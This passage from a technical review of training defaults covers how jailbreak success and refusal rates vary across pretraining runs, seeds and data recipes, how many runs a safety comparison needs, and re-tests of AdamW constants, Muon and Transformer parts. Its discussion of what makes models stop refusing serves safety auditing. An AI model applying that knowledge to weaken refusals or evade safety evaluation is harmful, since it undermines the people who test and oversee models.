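where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how well each model's profile agrees with a repeat measurement of the same model. For example, an observed correlation of 0.930 between two models with reliabilities of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 97% |
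| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 66% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | 61% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Most of the drop comes from changing the pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. Chang and colleagues had wrongly predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the seed.

Even the lowest figure looks high because some prompts are easier than others for every model to refuse. The researchers could estimate and subtract this general difficulty for 1,212 of the prompts. The correlation was then 0.946 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.421 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.365 between models from runs on different data.

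The picture changes for how often a model fails. The researchers divided the variance of the models' average non-refusal rates into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The intervals are wide because the study has only 25 data recipes. The data are probably the largest source, but the figures don't rule out that the pretraining run matters more.

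These findings do not conflict, because a correlation does not depend on the average failure rate. Suppose model A fails on four prompts 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the time, and model B fails on them 60, 40, 20 and 0 percent of the time. Their correlation is 1, although A fails 50 percent of the time on average and B 30 percent. Model C, with rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, has the same average as A but a correlation with it of −1. In the study, changing the data recipe has an effect more like the difference between A and B, and changing the pretraining run has an effect somewhat like a much milder version of the difference between A and C. Over thousands of prompts, many of the differences between runs cancel out in the average, while a shift that affects most prompts in the same direction remains.

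For an auditor, a failure rate from one model is therefore partial evidence about the training recipe, but a list of the prompts that caused the failures is mostly evidence about that one training run. The most effective type of jailbreak also varies between runs. It was the same for both models in 67 percent of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

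### How small a detail is enough

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. Only the hardware, the software and tiny rounding differences from parallel computing could vary, yet models from these runs correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data, the correlation was 0.985 between models from one run and 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds. In a separate short test, two runs on the same machine had slightly different weights after a single step.

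Small models are thus highly sensitive to details that nobody chooses, at least in which jailbreaks succeed against them. An auditor cannot assume that using the same seed for the default and its alternative removes the noise from the comparison, because the two runs will diverge anyway.

The main result applies only to models with the same post-training. When the researchers kept the pretraining runs but replaced the safety examples in post-training with other public ones, the correlation between the old and new versions of a run fell to 0.558. The average non-refusal rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 49 to 25 percent. Deliberately changing the safety data mattered more than a new pretraining run. The drop in correlation came almost entirely from one of the two sources of prompts, possibly because the original safety data included similar prompts from that source.

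The study's judge, WildGuard, is a weakness. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with only 53 percent of its non-refusal labels. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate across the 150 models from 53 percent to about 28 percent. Their hand labels on four models still showed closer agreement within a pretraining run than between runs, with a difference in correlation of 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294).

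Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested the condition more directly, using models they had checked for similar scores. They made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1 percent of the total. They then trained all six on the same data to follow instructions. After this, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction-following and general ability.

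Both copies then went through the same training on which of two answers people would find more helpful. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the copy last trained on ordinary web text, but by only 24.0 points in the copy last trained on critiques of unsafe answers. The critiques gave little protection when they came earlier in training and web text came last. Training the two copies to find greatest common divisors, which has nothing to do with safety, reduced refusals by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the critiques copy.

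Matched scores can therefore hide a difference that appears only at the next stage of training. But the protected copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier of harmful content found at most a weak difference between the two copies. The effect also shrank when Lu and colleagues inserted the same text later in pretraining, from a 9-point advantage after 49 billion tokens to 3 points after 504 billion and about half a point after 4 trillion. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a small amount of text added late may matter much less for them.

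### How many runs a comparison needs

The shares of variance from the 150 models give a first estimate of how many runs an auditor needs. Let the total variance be 100 units, so that 49 come from the data recipe, 32 from the pretraining run and 19 from the post-training seed. With one model from each of two data recipes, the noise in the difference between them has a variance of

$$2\times(32+19)=102$$

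The true differences between data recipes have a variance of 2 × 49 = 98. Noise and signal are therefore about equally large. With $n$ pretraining runs per data recipe and $m$ post-training seeds per run, the noise is

$$2\left(\frac{32}{n}+\frac{19}{nm}\right)$$

Five pretraining runs, each with one post-training seed, reduce the variance to about 20. Five post-training seeds on a single pretraining run reduce it only to about 72, because extra post-training seeds don't reduce the 32 units from pretraining.

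The estimate depends on the judge. When Chang and colleagues used a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the shares changed to 23 percent for the data recipe, 49 percent for the pretraining run and 28 percent for the post-training seed.

| Models per data recipe | Noise, WildGuard (signal 98) | Noise, Qwen3Guard (signal 46) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 1 post-training seed | 102 | 154 |
| 1 run, 5 post-training seeds | 72 | 109 |
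| 3 runs, 1 seed each | 34 | 51 |
| 5 runs, 1 seed each | 20 | 31 |

In 23 percent of single-model comparisons, the data recipe that looked safer had the worse average over all six of its models.

The signal in this example is the typical difference between two bodies of training text. Changing a clipping threshold may have a much smaller effect, and an auditor should then plan in percentage points. By WildGuard's count, a single model's failure rate typically lies $\sigma=3.44$ points from the average for its data recipe. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ points four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each side needs roughly

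$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

pretraining runs. That is 2 runs for a difference of 10 points, 8 for 5 points and 47 for 2 points. (The formula is somewhat optimistic when $n$ is very small.)

Pretraining takes up nearly all of the computing time. In the study, one pretraining run of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 745 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics chip, while post-training and testing took about 32. Comparing two options with eight runs each would need about 12,400 chip-hours. That is slightly more than the 150-model study used in total, because it relied mostly on existing pretraining runs. Such a test is practical for small models but not for a developer's largest, so the developer will usually have to test defaults at small scale and then test the large model separately.

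### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for comparing a default with an alternative.

1. **Change one setting.** As in any ablation, the rest stays fixed, including the training budget and the evaluation. If the alternative works only together with some other change, the auditor is testing the combination and should report it that way.

2. **Tune both sides equally.** A badly tuned model may behave worse simply because it is a worse model. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes a suitable protocol, with a separate search for the best learning rate and schedule for each optimiser and everything else fixed.

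3. **Repeat pretraining.** Each side needs several full runs, and their number should follow from the smallest difference that would matter. If money is short, another pretraining run is worth more than several post-training seeds on an existing one.

4. **Apply identical post-training.** Every model gets the same examples and settings. The auditor should measure behaviour after each stage, since differences can stay hidden until the next one. If the result is important, a repeat with different safety data will show whether it depends on the first set.

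5. **Fix the outcomes and the reading rules beforehand.** The auditor writes down which behaviours to measure, how large a change would matter and which results would count as inconclusive. With five runs on each side, the margin of error is about 4 points in either direction. Finding no difference would then not rule out a change of 3 points, and the rules should say so before anyone sees the data.

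6. **Compare models of similar ability.** If the new setting makes training faster, its models will be more capable after the same number of steps, and that alone may change how they respond to harmful requests. A second comparison can use shorter runs that reach the same loss as the default, each with a complete learning-rate schedule.

7. **Check the judge.** People should label a sample of answers without knowing which side they came from, and a second automatic judge should score all of them.

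The auditor needs to measure several outcomes because one can change without the others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 percent. A higher share made models more resistant to jailbreaks, although most of the gain came from the first 5 percent. It had little effect on the results of two tests of the models' values, which depended mainly on pretraining. A team that measured only jailbreaks could have missed an effect of pretraining on values. The auditor should also measure refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a setting that makes a model refuse everything will look like an improvement.

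Ability matters partly because an automatic judge can label an incompetent answer unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on several harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some models that had trained on multiple-choice tests answered the unsafe questions with a single letter. Such answers can't help anyone do harm, but the automatic judge Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe. An auditor should therefore check that answers are coherent before counting any as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the set of questions or the judge.

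### What remains untested

The 150-model study varied the data and the seeds but kept the architecture and the optimiser fixed. It is strong evidence that refusals can differ between runs, and moderate evidence that training data affect how often a model fails. It contains no evidence about whether Adam's constants, the clipping threshold or the architecture consistently affect refusals.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) applied the same three post-training methods to models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The internal workings of refusal differed between the families, as did how reliably the researchers could steer it. This only hints that architecture affects refusal, because the models also differ in their data, tokenisers and much else.

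Researchers have measured how the choice of optimiser affects forgetting, which might extend to safety training, but the two results below do not measure refusals. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that models pretrained with Muon differ from those pretrained with AdamW in the trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old knowledge. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that, in models of 1.2 billion parameters, the two optimisers caused similar forgetting of earlier fine-tuning when they had changed the model's predictions by the same amount.

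The other large gap in the evidence is model size. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, but tested nothing larger. Their post-training also stopped before the reinforcement learning that many current models go through. They cite a set of ten 7-billion-parameter runs that took about 15,000 chip-hours each on an older chip. If larger models vary as much as small ones do, detecting a 5-point difference would take eight runs per side, or about 240,000 chip-hours in total at that rate.

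## Re-testing optimiser settings

Most optimiser settings are single numbers, so an auditor can change one without altering the data or the network. Since 2025, researchers have trained thousands of small models to check values introduced between 2014 and 2020. Several developers have also replaced AdamW, the standard optimiser, with a newer one.

### What AdamW computes

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, sets out the calculation. At each step, both averages move a small fraction of the way towards the newest value:

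$$m_t=m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)(g_t-m_{t-1}),\qquad v_t=v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)(g_t^2-v_{t-1})$$

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so AdamW scales them up and then moves the parameters $\theta$:

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

| Constant | What it does | Common value in language models |
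|---|---|---|
| $\eta$, the learning rate | Scales every step | Depends on model size and changes during the run |
| $\beta_1$ | Sets how many recent gradients dominate $m$, roughly $1/(1-\beta_1)$ | 0.9, or 10 steps |
| $\beta_2$ | Does the same for the squared gradients in $v$ | 0.95, or 20 steps |
| $\varepsilon$ | Keeps the division stable when $v$ is tiny | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| $\lambda$, the weight decay | Shrinks each parameter by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at every step | 0.1 |

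The division makes the step almost independent of the gradient's size. A parameter moves by $\eta$ at each step whether its gradient stays at 5 or at 0.05. If the gradient alternates between 5 and −5, the gradients nearly cancel in the average $m$, and with $\beta_1=0.9$ the parameter moves by only about a twentieth of $\eta$ at each step.

The W in AdamW stands for weight decay. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) pointed out that common versions of Adam added a penalty on large weights to the gradient. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as shrinking the weights directly. In Adam, the penalty is also divided by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so parameters with large gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW shrinks the weights separately, which improved results on image classification.

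When Wen and colleagues searched for the best settings of eleven optimisers on small language models, AdamW did best with a weight decay ($\lambda$) of about 0.1, which is the usual value. Lion and Kron did best with about 0.6 and 0.5. A team that uses 0.1 for another optimiser may therefore put that optimiser at a disadvantage.

### Where the momentum values came from

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba's *Adam* (2014) introduced the Adam optimiser and recommended $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ as good settings "for the tested machine learning problems". Those problems didn't include transformers, which date from 2017. According to *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review of tuning methods, most deep learning frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, adopted the suggested values. Google trained BERT, a transformer, with the same $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in 2018.

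When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it kept $\beta_1$ at 0.9 but lowered $\beta_2$ to 0.95, which shortened the average of squared gradients from about 1,000 steps to about 20. Meta used both values for Llama 2 in 2023 and raised $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$. DeepSeek used the same $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for DeepSeek-V3. Heilman and Mohanty quote the sentence from each paper that states these settings, and none of those sentences gives a reason for them.

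A reason did appear later. Orvieto and Gower write that a lower $\beta_2$ helps prevent sudden jumps in the loss, and they cite two studies from 2025. Simple arithmetic shows why it might. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that each step has size $\eta$, and then the gradient jumps to 10. Ten steps later the step size depends on how quickly $v$ has caught up:

| $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $m$ | $\sqrt{v}$ | Step size |
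|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 1.4 | $4.9\,\eta$ |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 6.9 | 6.4 | $1.1\,\eta$ |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 8.1 | $0.8\,\eta$ |

With the 2014 values, the parameter takes steps almost five times the normal size just when its gradient has become unusually large. The GPT-3 team may have known this in 2020, but they did not state it in the sentence that gives the settings.

*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still calls 0.9 and 0.999 "a reliable starting point for most vision and language model training", but most published language models were trained with a different conventional pair of constants.

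Mathematical theory can't settle the choice. Kingma and Ba's paper included a proof that Adam converges on the best answer in a class of simple problems, but in 2018 other researchers showed that the proof was wrong for settings such as these. Heilman and Mohanty have now extended the counterexample to every pair of values. In their problem, the slope is slightly above 2 at one step and −1 at the next two, and this cycle repeats. The slopes in each cycle add up to a small positive number, so the parameter should move left. Adam moves it right because the large slope inflates $v$, which shrinks that slope's own step the most. The same failure occurs with AdamW and Muon. Nobody trains language models on problems like this one, so the result mainly means that evidence for any particular values has to come from experiments.

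### Re-testing the momentum values

Orvieto and Gower ran the largest published test of the two constants in May 2025, training more than 1,300 language models. In their main experiment, they trained a 160-million-parameter network on 3.2 billion tokens with each of 200 combinations of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and learning rate, so that they could test each pair of constants at a learning rate that suited it.

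The best $\beta_2$ rose with $\beta_1$. For each of the five values of $\beta_1$ tested, setting $\beta_2$ equal to it gave a nearly optimal result. Further tests used smaller or larger batches, shorter passages, a different text collection or no weight decay, and the pattern held in most cases. At every batch size, equal values gave a perplexity within 0.3 points of that from the best $\beta_2$ available. At the typical perplexity of about 22, a 0.3-point difference is roughly 0.014 nats, which is no larger than the difference that changing the seed can make in a small model.

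They then trained 44 models of about 420 million parameters and found the usual pair of 0.9 and 0.95 "quite suboptimal". They recommend equal values as the default for models of similar size.

Other searches give less consistent answers. The AdamW search by Wen and colleagues could change both constants and still ended at 0.9 and 0.98 in the example they print. It changed one setting at a time, though, so it could have missed an improvement that requires changing both constants together. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 configurations for each of two very small language models. The winning $\beta_2$ was 0.95 for one and 0.99 for the other, although the models differed mainly in size. This selection used one seed, so some of the difference may be chance.

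Two papers from 2026 take up the idea of equal values. Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, explain what changes when the constants match. They split Adam's step into several parts, one of which comes from the two averages responding to a change in gradient size at different speeds. That part is proportional to

$$(\tau_2-\tau_1)\,\frac{d\log|g|}{dt}$$

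where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the lengths of the two averages. It is what inflates the step in the first row of the table above, and it disappears only when the lengths are equal. In six vision and language tasks, equal values usually made the size of the steps vary more smoothly. The paper does not claim that this leads to better models.

The same team then asked which single value to use. In *Refresh-Scaling the Memory of Balanced Adam* (2026), they tried 13 values in each of 11 experiments and proposed tying the value to the length of training:

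$$\beta=1-\frac{1000}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps during which the model is still improving. The rule brought all 11 experiments within 1 percent of the best loss, while a fixed value of 0.944 did so in nine. On average the fixed value was slightly better, with a gap of 0.29 percent against 0.31. In four of the five language experiments 0.944 was the best value they tried, so the rule helped mostly with images. For a run with 366,000 useful steps, about the length of Kirouane's runs, the rule would give 0.997. That is far beyond the longest horizon in the study, 40,000 steps, and nobody should adopt it there without a test. Since every run used equal values, the study also has no direct comparison with 0.9 and 0.95.

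The usual pair belongs under *contradicted by later tests*, but only provisionally, because the contrary evidence comes mainly from one team and covers models only up to 420 million parameters. The likely gain from switching to 0.95 and 0.95 is small, but the switch means changing only one number, and several recent studies already use those values. A developer who trains small test models before every large run can try the new pair on them at almost no extra cost.

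### How a weak baseline produces a doubling

The learning rate matters far more than either momentum constant, and poorly chosen rates have distorted years of research on new optimisers. The GPT-3 recipe gives a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of roughly 100 million parameters. Inventors of new optimisers often trained AdamW at that rate and reported that their own method was twice as fast. Wen and colleagues found that a better learning rate for AdamW can account for that whole gap. In their example search, the best rate was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

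They measure speed by asking how much data AdamW would need to match a rival. They first fit a curve to the loss of well-tuned AdamW models trained on different amounts of data $D$:

$$\hat L(D)=\alpha D^{-B}+c$$

If a rival reaches some loss after $D_{\text{rival}}$ tokens and the curve reaches the same loss at $D_{\text{AdamW}}$, the speedup is $D_{\text{AdamW}}/D_{\text{rival}}$.

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose that tuned AdamW reaches a loss of $\hat L(D)=1.2\,D^{-0.3}+2.3$ after training on $D$ billion tokens, and that AdamW with a copied learning rate needs about 1.8 times as much data to reach any given loss.

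| Optimiser | Loss after 2 billion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 3.25 | Speedup of the new optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, copied learning rate | 3.47 | 4.0 billion | 2.0 |
| AdamW, tuned learning rate | 3.27 | 2.2 billion | 1.1 |
| New optimiser | 3.25 | 2.0 billion | |

The inventor's measurements are all correct and the new optimiser is better, but nearly all of the reported doubling comes from the baseline's learning rate. In this example, the true speedup of 1.1 lowers the loss by less than 0.03 nats, a difference that a single pair of runs could easily exaggerate or hide.

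To avoid this problem, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped that much. They did this at several model sizes and amounts of data, starting from about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of efficient training. For models of 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from the results for smaller models. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the predicted settings.

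Against this baseline, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The advantage shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best rivals were about 1.1 times as fast. They also no longer scored higher on benchmarks. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent on ten tests and Muon averaged 66.98 percent.

Wen and colleagues found two other ways a comparison can go wrong. Optimisers' rankings often change late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a comparison at the halfway point can favour the wrong one. Faulty code can also lead researchers to choose the wrong settings for a baseline. The developers of an optimiser called Sophia used the learning rate for AdamW that worked best in their software, but the software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made that rate much lower than it would be with proper shuffling. With shuffled data, Sophia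 had no significant advantage over AdamW in models below 500 million parameters.

### Why two careful audits disagree

Semenov and colleagues ran a similar audit at about the same time. The two teams agree that weight decay matters, that the learning rate should fall to a small value by the end of training, and that some refinements of AdamW are faster than the original. They disagree about Muon. Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimisers AdEMAMix and Mars above it, while Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than Mars.

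Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues used about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens per step in their most thoroughly tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and AdEMAMix and Mars help by reducing that noise. A large batch already averages out most of the noise, so the two optimisers help less. The teams used different batch sizes partly because they had different hardware. Semenov and colleagues seem to have used between one and eight graphics chips at a time, while Wen and colleagues used 128 smaller chips that run efficiently only with large batches.

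Batch size can't be the whole explanation. Semenov and colleagues also trained models of 720 million parameters with a million tokens per step and still got different results. For those models they used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some of them carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at a similar size, and also gave Muon a separate rate for the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Their explanation is plausible, but they call it the result of an initial investigation, and neither team has repeated the other's experiment with only the batch size changed. Until someone does, an auditor should trust whichever audit used a batch size closer to the planned run's.

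### Muon and whether AdamW was locked in

AdamW treats every parameter as a separate number. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient, as AdamW does, and factors it in principle as

$$M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ describe directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction. Muon then steps along $UV^{\top}$, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal. A direction that appears weakly in the gradient therefore gets as large a step as a dominant one.

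Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales $M$ down and then applies a formula that changes each strength $s$ to

$$3.4445\,s-4.7750\,s^3+2.0315\,s^5$$

usually five times. A strength of 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and finally 0.70. A strength of 1 also ends at 0.70, so a hundredfold difference has vanished.

By late 2025, Wen and colleagues could name only one prominent model whose developers had abandoned AdamW for a newer optimiser: Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which used a variant of Muon. Others followed in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the network because it converged faster and trained more stably, while keeping AdamW for a few parts, including the embeddings and the output layer. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the same company also replaced Adam on the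 embeddings and output layer with a method that needs less memory. It applied Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and the paper cites GLM 5 and Kimi K3 as confirming that this helps. All of these developers publish parts of their recipes, and companies that don't may be using either optimiser.

The best large-scale evidence comes from NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which reports training models with up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active per token) on up to 3 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and kept working at batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. Wen and colleagues had extended their curves to 7 billion parameters and expected Muon to do slightly worse than AdamW at that size. NVIDIA's much larger batches may explain the difference.

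The benchmark results are less clear than the loss results. With equal batch sizes, Muon raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 79.7 to 82.5 and left its coding score unchanged at 62.2. In the 72-billion-parameter model, where Muon used twice the batch size, the coding score was 4.5 points higher and the mathematics score 3.3 points lower. Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates between optimisers by formula instead of tuning each one, so they have not ruled out the baseline problem.

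Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW in two ways that help separate merit from a hardware advantage. Given the same data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. Given the same time on one graphics chip, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW was ahead by 3 to 7 percent on language. Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time, and AdamW's took less than a tenth. This gap suggests that the code and model size matter, since the networks had at most 34 million parameters and the researchers used Muon's basic reference code. Wen and colleagues put Muon's overhead at under 10 percent per step with a good implementation.

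AdamW's one real advantage in that study was that it did better with very little tuning. The researchers estimated that a team trying only one random configuration would end up 7.5 percent worse than the best available result if it used AdamW, and 13.7 percent worse if it used Muon. With ten tries, the figures were 0.1 and 0.7 percent. A group that can't do much tuning has a good reason to keep the default.

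Switching from AdamW to Muon took engineering work as well as tuning. A developer can divide AdamW's work among thousands of chips in any way, because each parameter is independent. Muon needs whole matrices, which the usual software splits into pieces. Khona and colleagues wrote a version that assigns entire layers to each chip, and NVIDIA released the code, so other developers have less work to do. This dependence of the optimiser on the surrounding software is an example of what David called technical interrelatedness, and it probably delayed the change. But developers began switching within about a year of Muon's publication, and they didn't have to coordinate, because each one benefited from its own switch. AdamW was therefore much closer to Betamax than to QWERTY, as a default that took moderate effort to replace.

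Many of AdamW's settings remain in use after teams switch to another optimiser. *DeepSeek-V4* scales Muon's steps to the usual size of AdamW's so that the team can reuse its AdamW settings. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) already refers to a "standard Muon setup", which includes a weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping at 1.0 and a multiplier of $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ for a matrix of $m$ rows and $n$ columns.

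The 0.2 comes from AdamW. According to Khona and colleagues, it approximates

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

which is 0.23 when $\beta_1=0.9$. With $\beta_1=0.95$ it would be 0.16. A team that copies 0.2 is therefore also copying a decision about Adam's momentum from 2014. The match makes switching cheap, and it may work well, but it is no substitute for tuning. Khona and colleagues found no benefit from Nesterov momentum, a small refinement that is part of both the standard setup and DeepSeek's version. An auditor should trace Muon's settings now, while few teams have copied them and the people who chose them can still explain why.

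### Whether the optimiser changes what a model learns

All these comparisons measure how quickly an optimiser reaches a low loss. But models with equal loss can behave differently, and the optimiser may influence which of them a training run produces. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that it does, and that researchers should design optimisers to produce models with particular properties, even if training takes longer.

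Their controlled evidence comes from small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one experiment, a network learned three versions of the task in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The researchers tuned three optimisers separately, started the networks from identical weights, and used ten seeds. Networks trained with Shampoo, a matrix-based relative of Muon, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with AdamW or plain gradient descent. The Shampoo networks also represented the images in fewer dimensions, which may leave more room for later learning. In a second experiment, the network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam it could reliably recognise only the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some ability to recognise earlier pairs.

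Pascanu and colleagues call their examples "more akin to thought experiments". Forgetting matters for safety because a model that forgets easily may stop refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it on harmless data. But the experiments did not include language models, so the effect may not carry over to them.

In a stricter test, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (*Same Error, Different Function*, 2026) trained four kinds of network to forecast how much share prices would vary, using plain gradient descent, Adam and Muon. Most combinations of network and optimiser were about equally accurate. They then gave each pair of optimisers the same starting weights and data order, and measured how far apart the forecasts were. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser moved the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as repeating a run with the same optimiser. The forecasts differed by 5 to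 17 percent of the typical error, although the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7 percent.

The exception was switching between Adam and Muon in a transformer, which made no more difference than repeating the run. This comparison is the closest to the choice language-model developers now face, but the transformers were small and trained on price histories, so the result is only weak evidence that switching would make little difference in a language model.

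Average scores can also hide a difference in rare cases. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, gave very small networks a task with three types of example, the rarest making up 10 percent. Muon's overall accuracy was only about 1 point higher than gradient descent with momentum's, but on the rarest type Muon scored 67.6 percent, compared with 55.6 for gradient descent with momentum and 56.0 for Adam. Dangerous requests are also rare in most training data, so a gap like this could matter for safety.

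However, Muon lost its advantage on the rare type when Zhang and Liu froze the weights attached to irrelevant inputs. All three optimisers then scored between 84 and 89 percent, and Muon came last. An auditor therefore can't assume that Muon will be better at rare cases under a different training recipe.

There is good evidence that an optimiser can change what a small network learns, but these studies provide no direct evidence that replacing AdamW with Muon makes a language model safer or less safe. Khona and colleagues tested knowledge, coding, mathematics and common sense. None of the studies measured refusals, truthfulness, toxicity or misaligned choices in a language model, or compared the internal features of language models trained with different optimisers.

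Comparing released models won't answer the question, because a company that changes its optimiser usually changes its data and architecture in the same release. A controlled test would need repeated pretraining runs with each optimiser. It would also need to compare the models at equal loss, because those trained with Muon will otherwise be slightly more capable.

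## Re-testing parts of the network

Changing the network usually means repeating pretraining, so developers have more reason to leave its parts alone than the optimiser's constants. Two large audits, from 2021 and 2026, compared many proposed replacements with the standard design, and in both, most replacements brought no improvement.

### The usual block and where it came from

Most large language models are stacks of Transformer blocks. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and developers have since settled on a modified version of its block. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents one token, a block computes

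$$a=x+\text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)),\qquad y=a+\text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(a))$$

Attention gives each earlier token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each weight sets how much its token contributes.

| Part | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | Adds each part's output to its input instead of replacing the input (the "$x+$" above) | Image recognition, 2016 |
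| Normalisation before each part | Rescales what the part reads and leaves the main path alone | A change to the 2017 design, which normalised afterwards |
| RMSNorm | Rescales numbers by dividing them by their root mean square | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 |
| SwiGLU | Adds a gate to the feed-forward part | Shazeer, 2020 |
| Rotary positions | Rotates the numbers behind each attention score by an angle that depends on position, so that scores reflect distance | Su and colleagues, 2021 |

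The residual connection is the oldest of these parts. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) point out that it had kept its original form for a decade while researchers redesigned almost everything around it. Its main benefit is that information from an early layer can reach a late one unchanged, which keeps the training of deep networks stable.

SwiGLU has the best-documented origin. An ordinary feed-forward part multiplies $x$ by a matrix, sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU uses three matrices:

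$$\text{FFN}(x)=\big(\text{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2,\qquad \text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so that one list controls how much of the other gets through. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared this design and four other gated ones with ReLU. The gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer narrowed them from 3,072 hidden units to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal.

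After full pretraining, the held-out loss was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. The gap of 0.041 is several times the spread among repeated shorter runs, which was 0.003 to 0.010. All five gated designs beat ReLU, and GeGLU, which uses a slightly different gate, reached 1.633, marginally better than SwiGLU. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, SwiGLU raised the average score from 72.8 to 74.6, though Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once.

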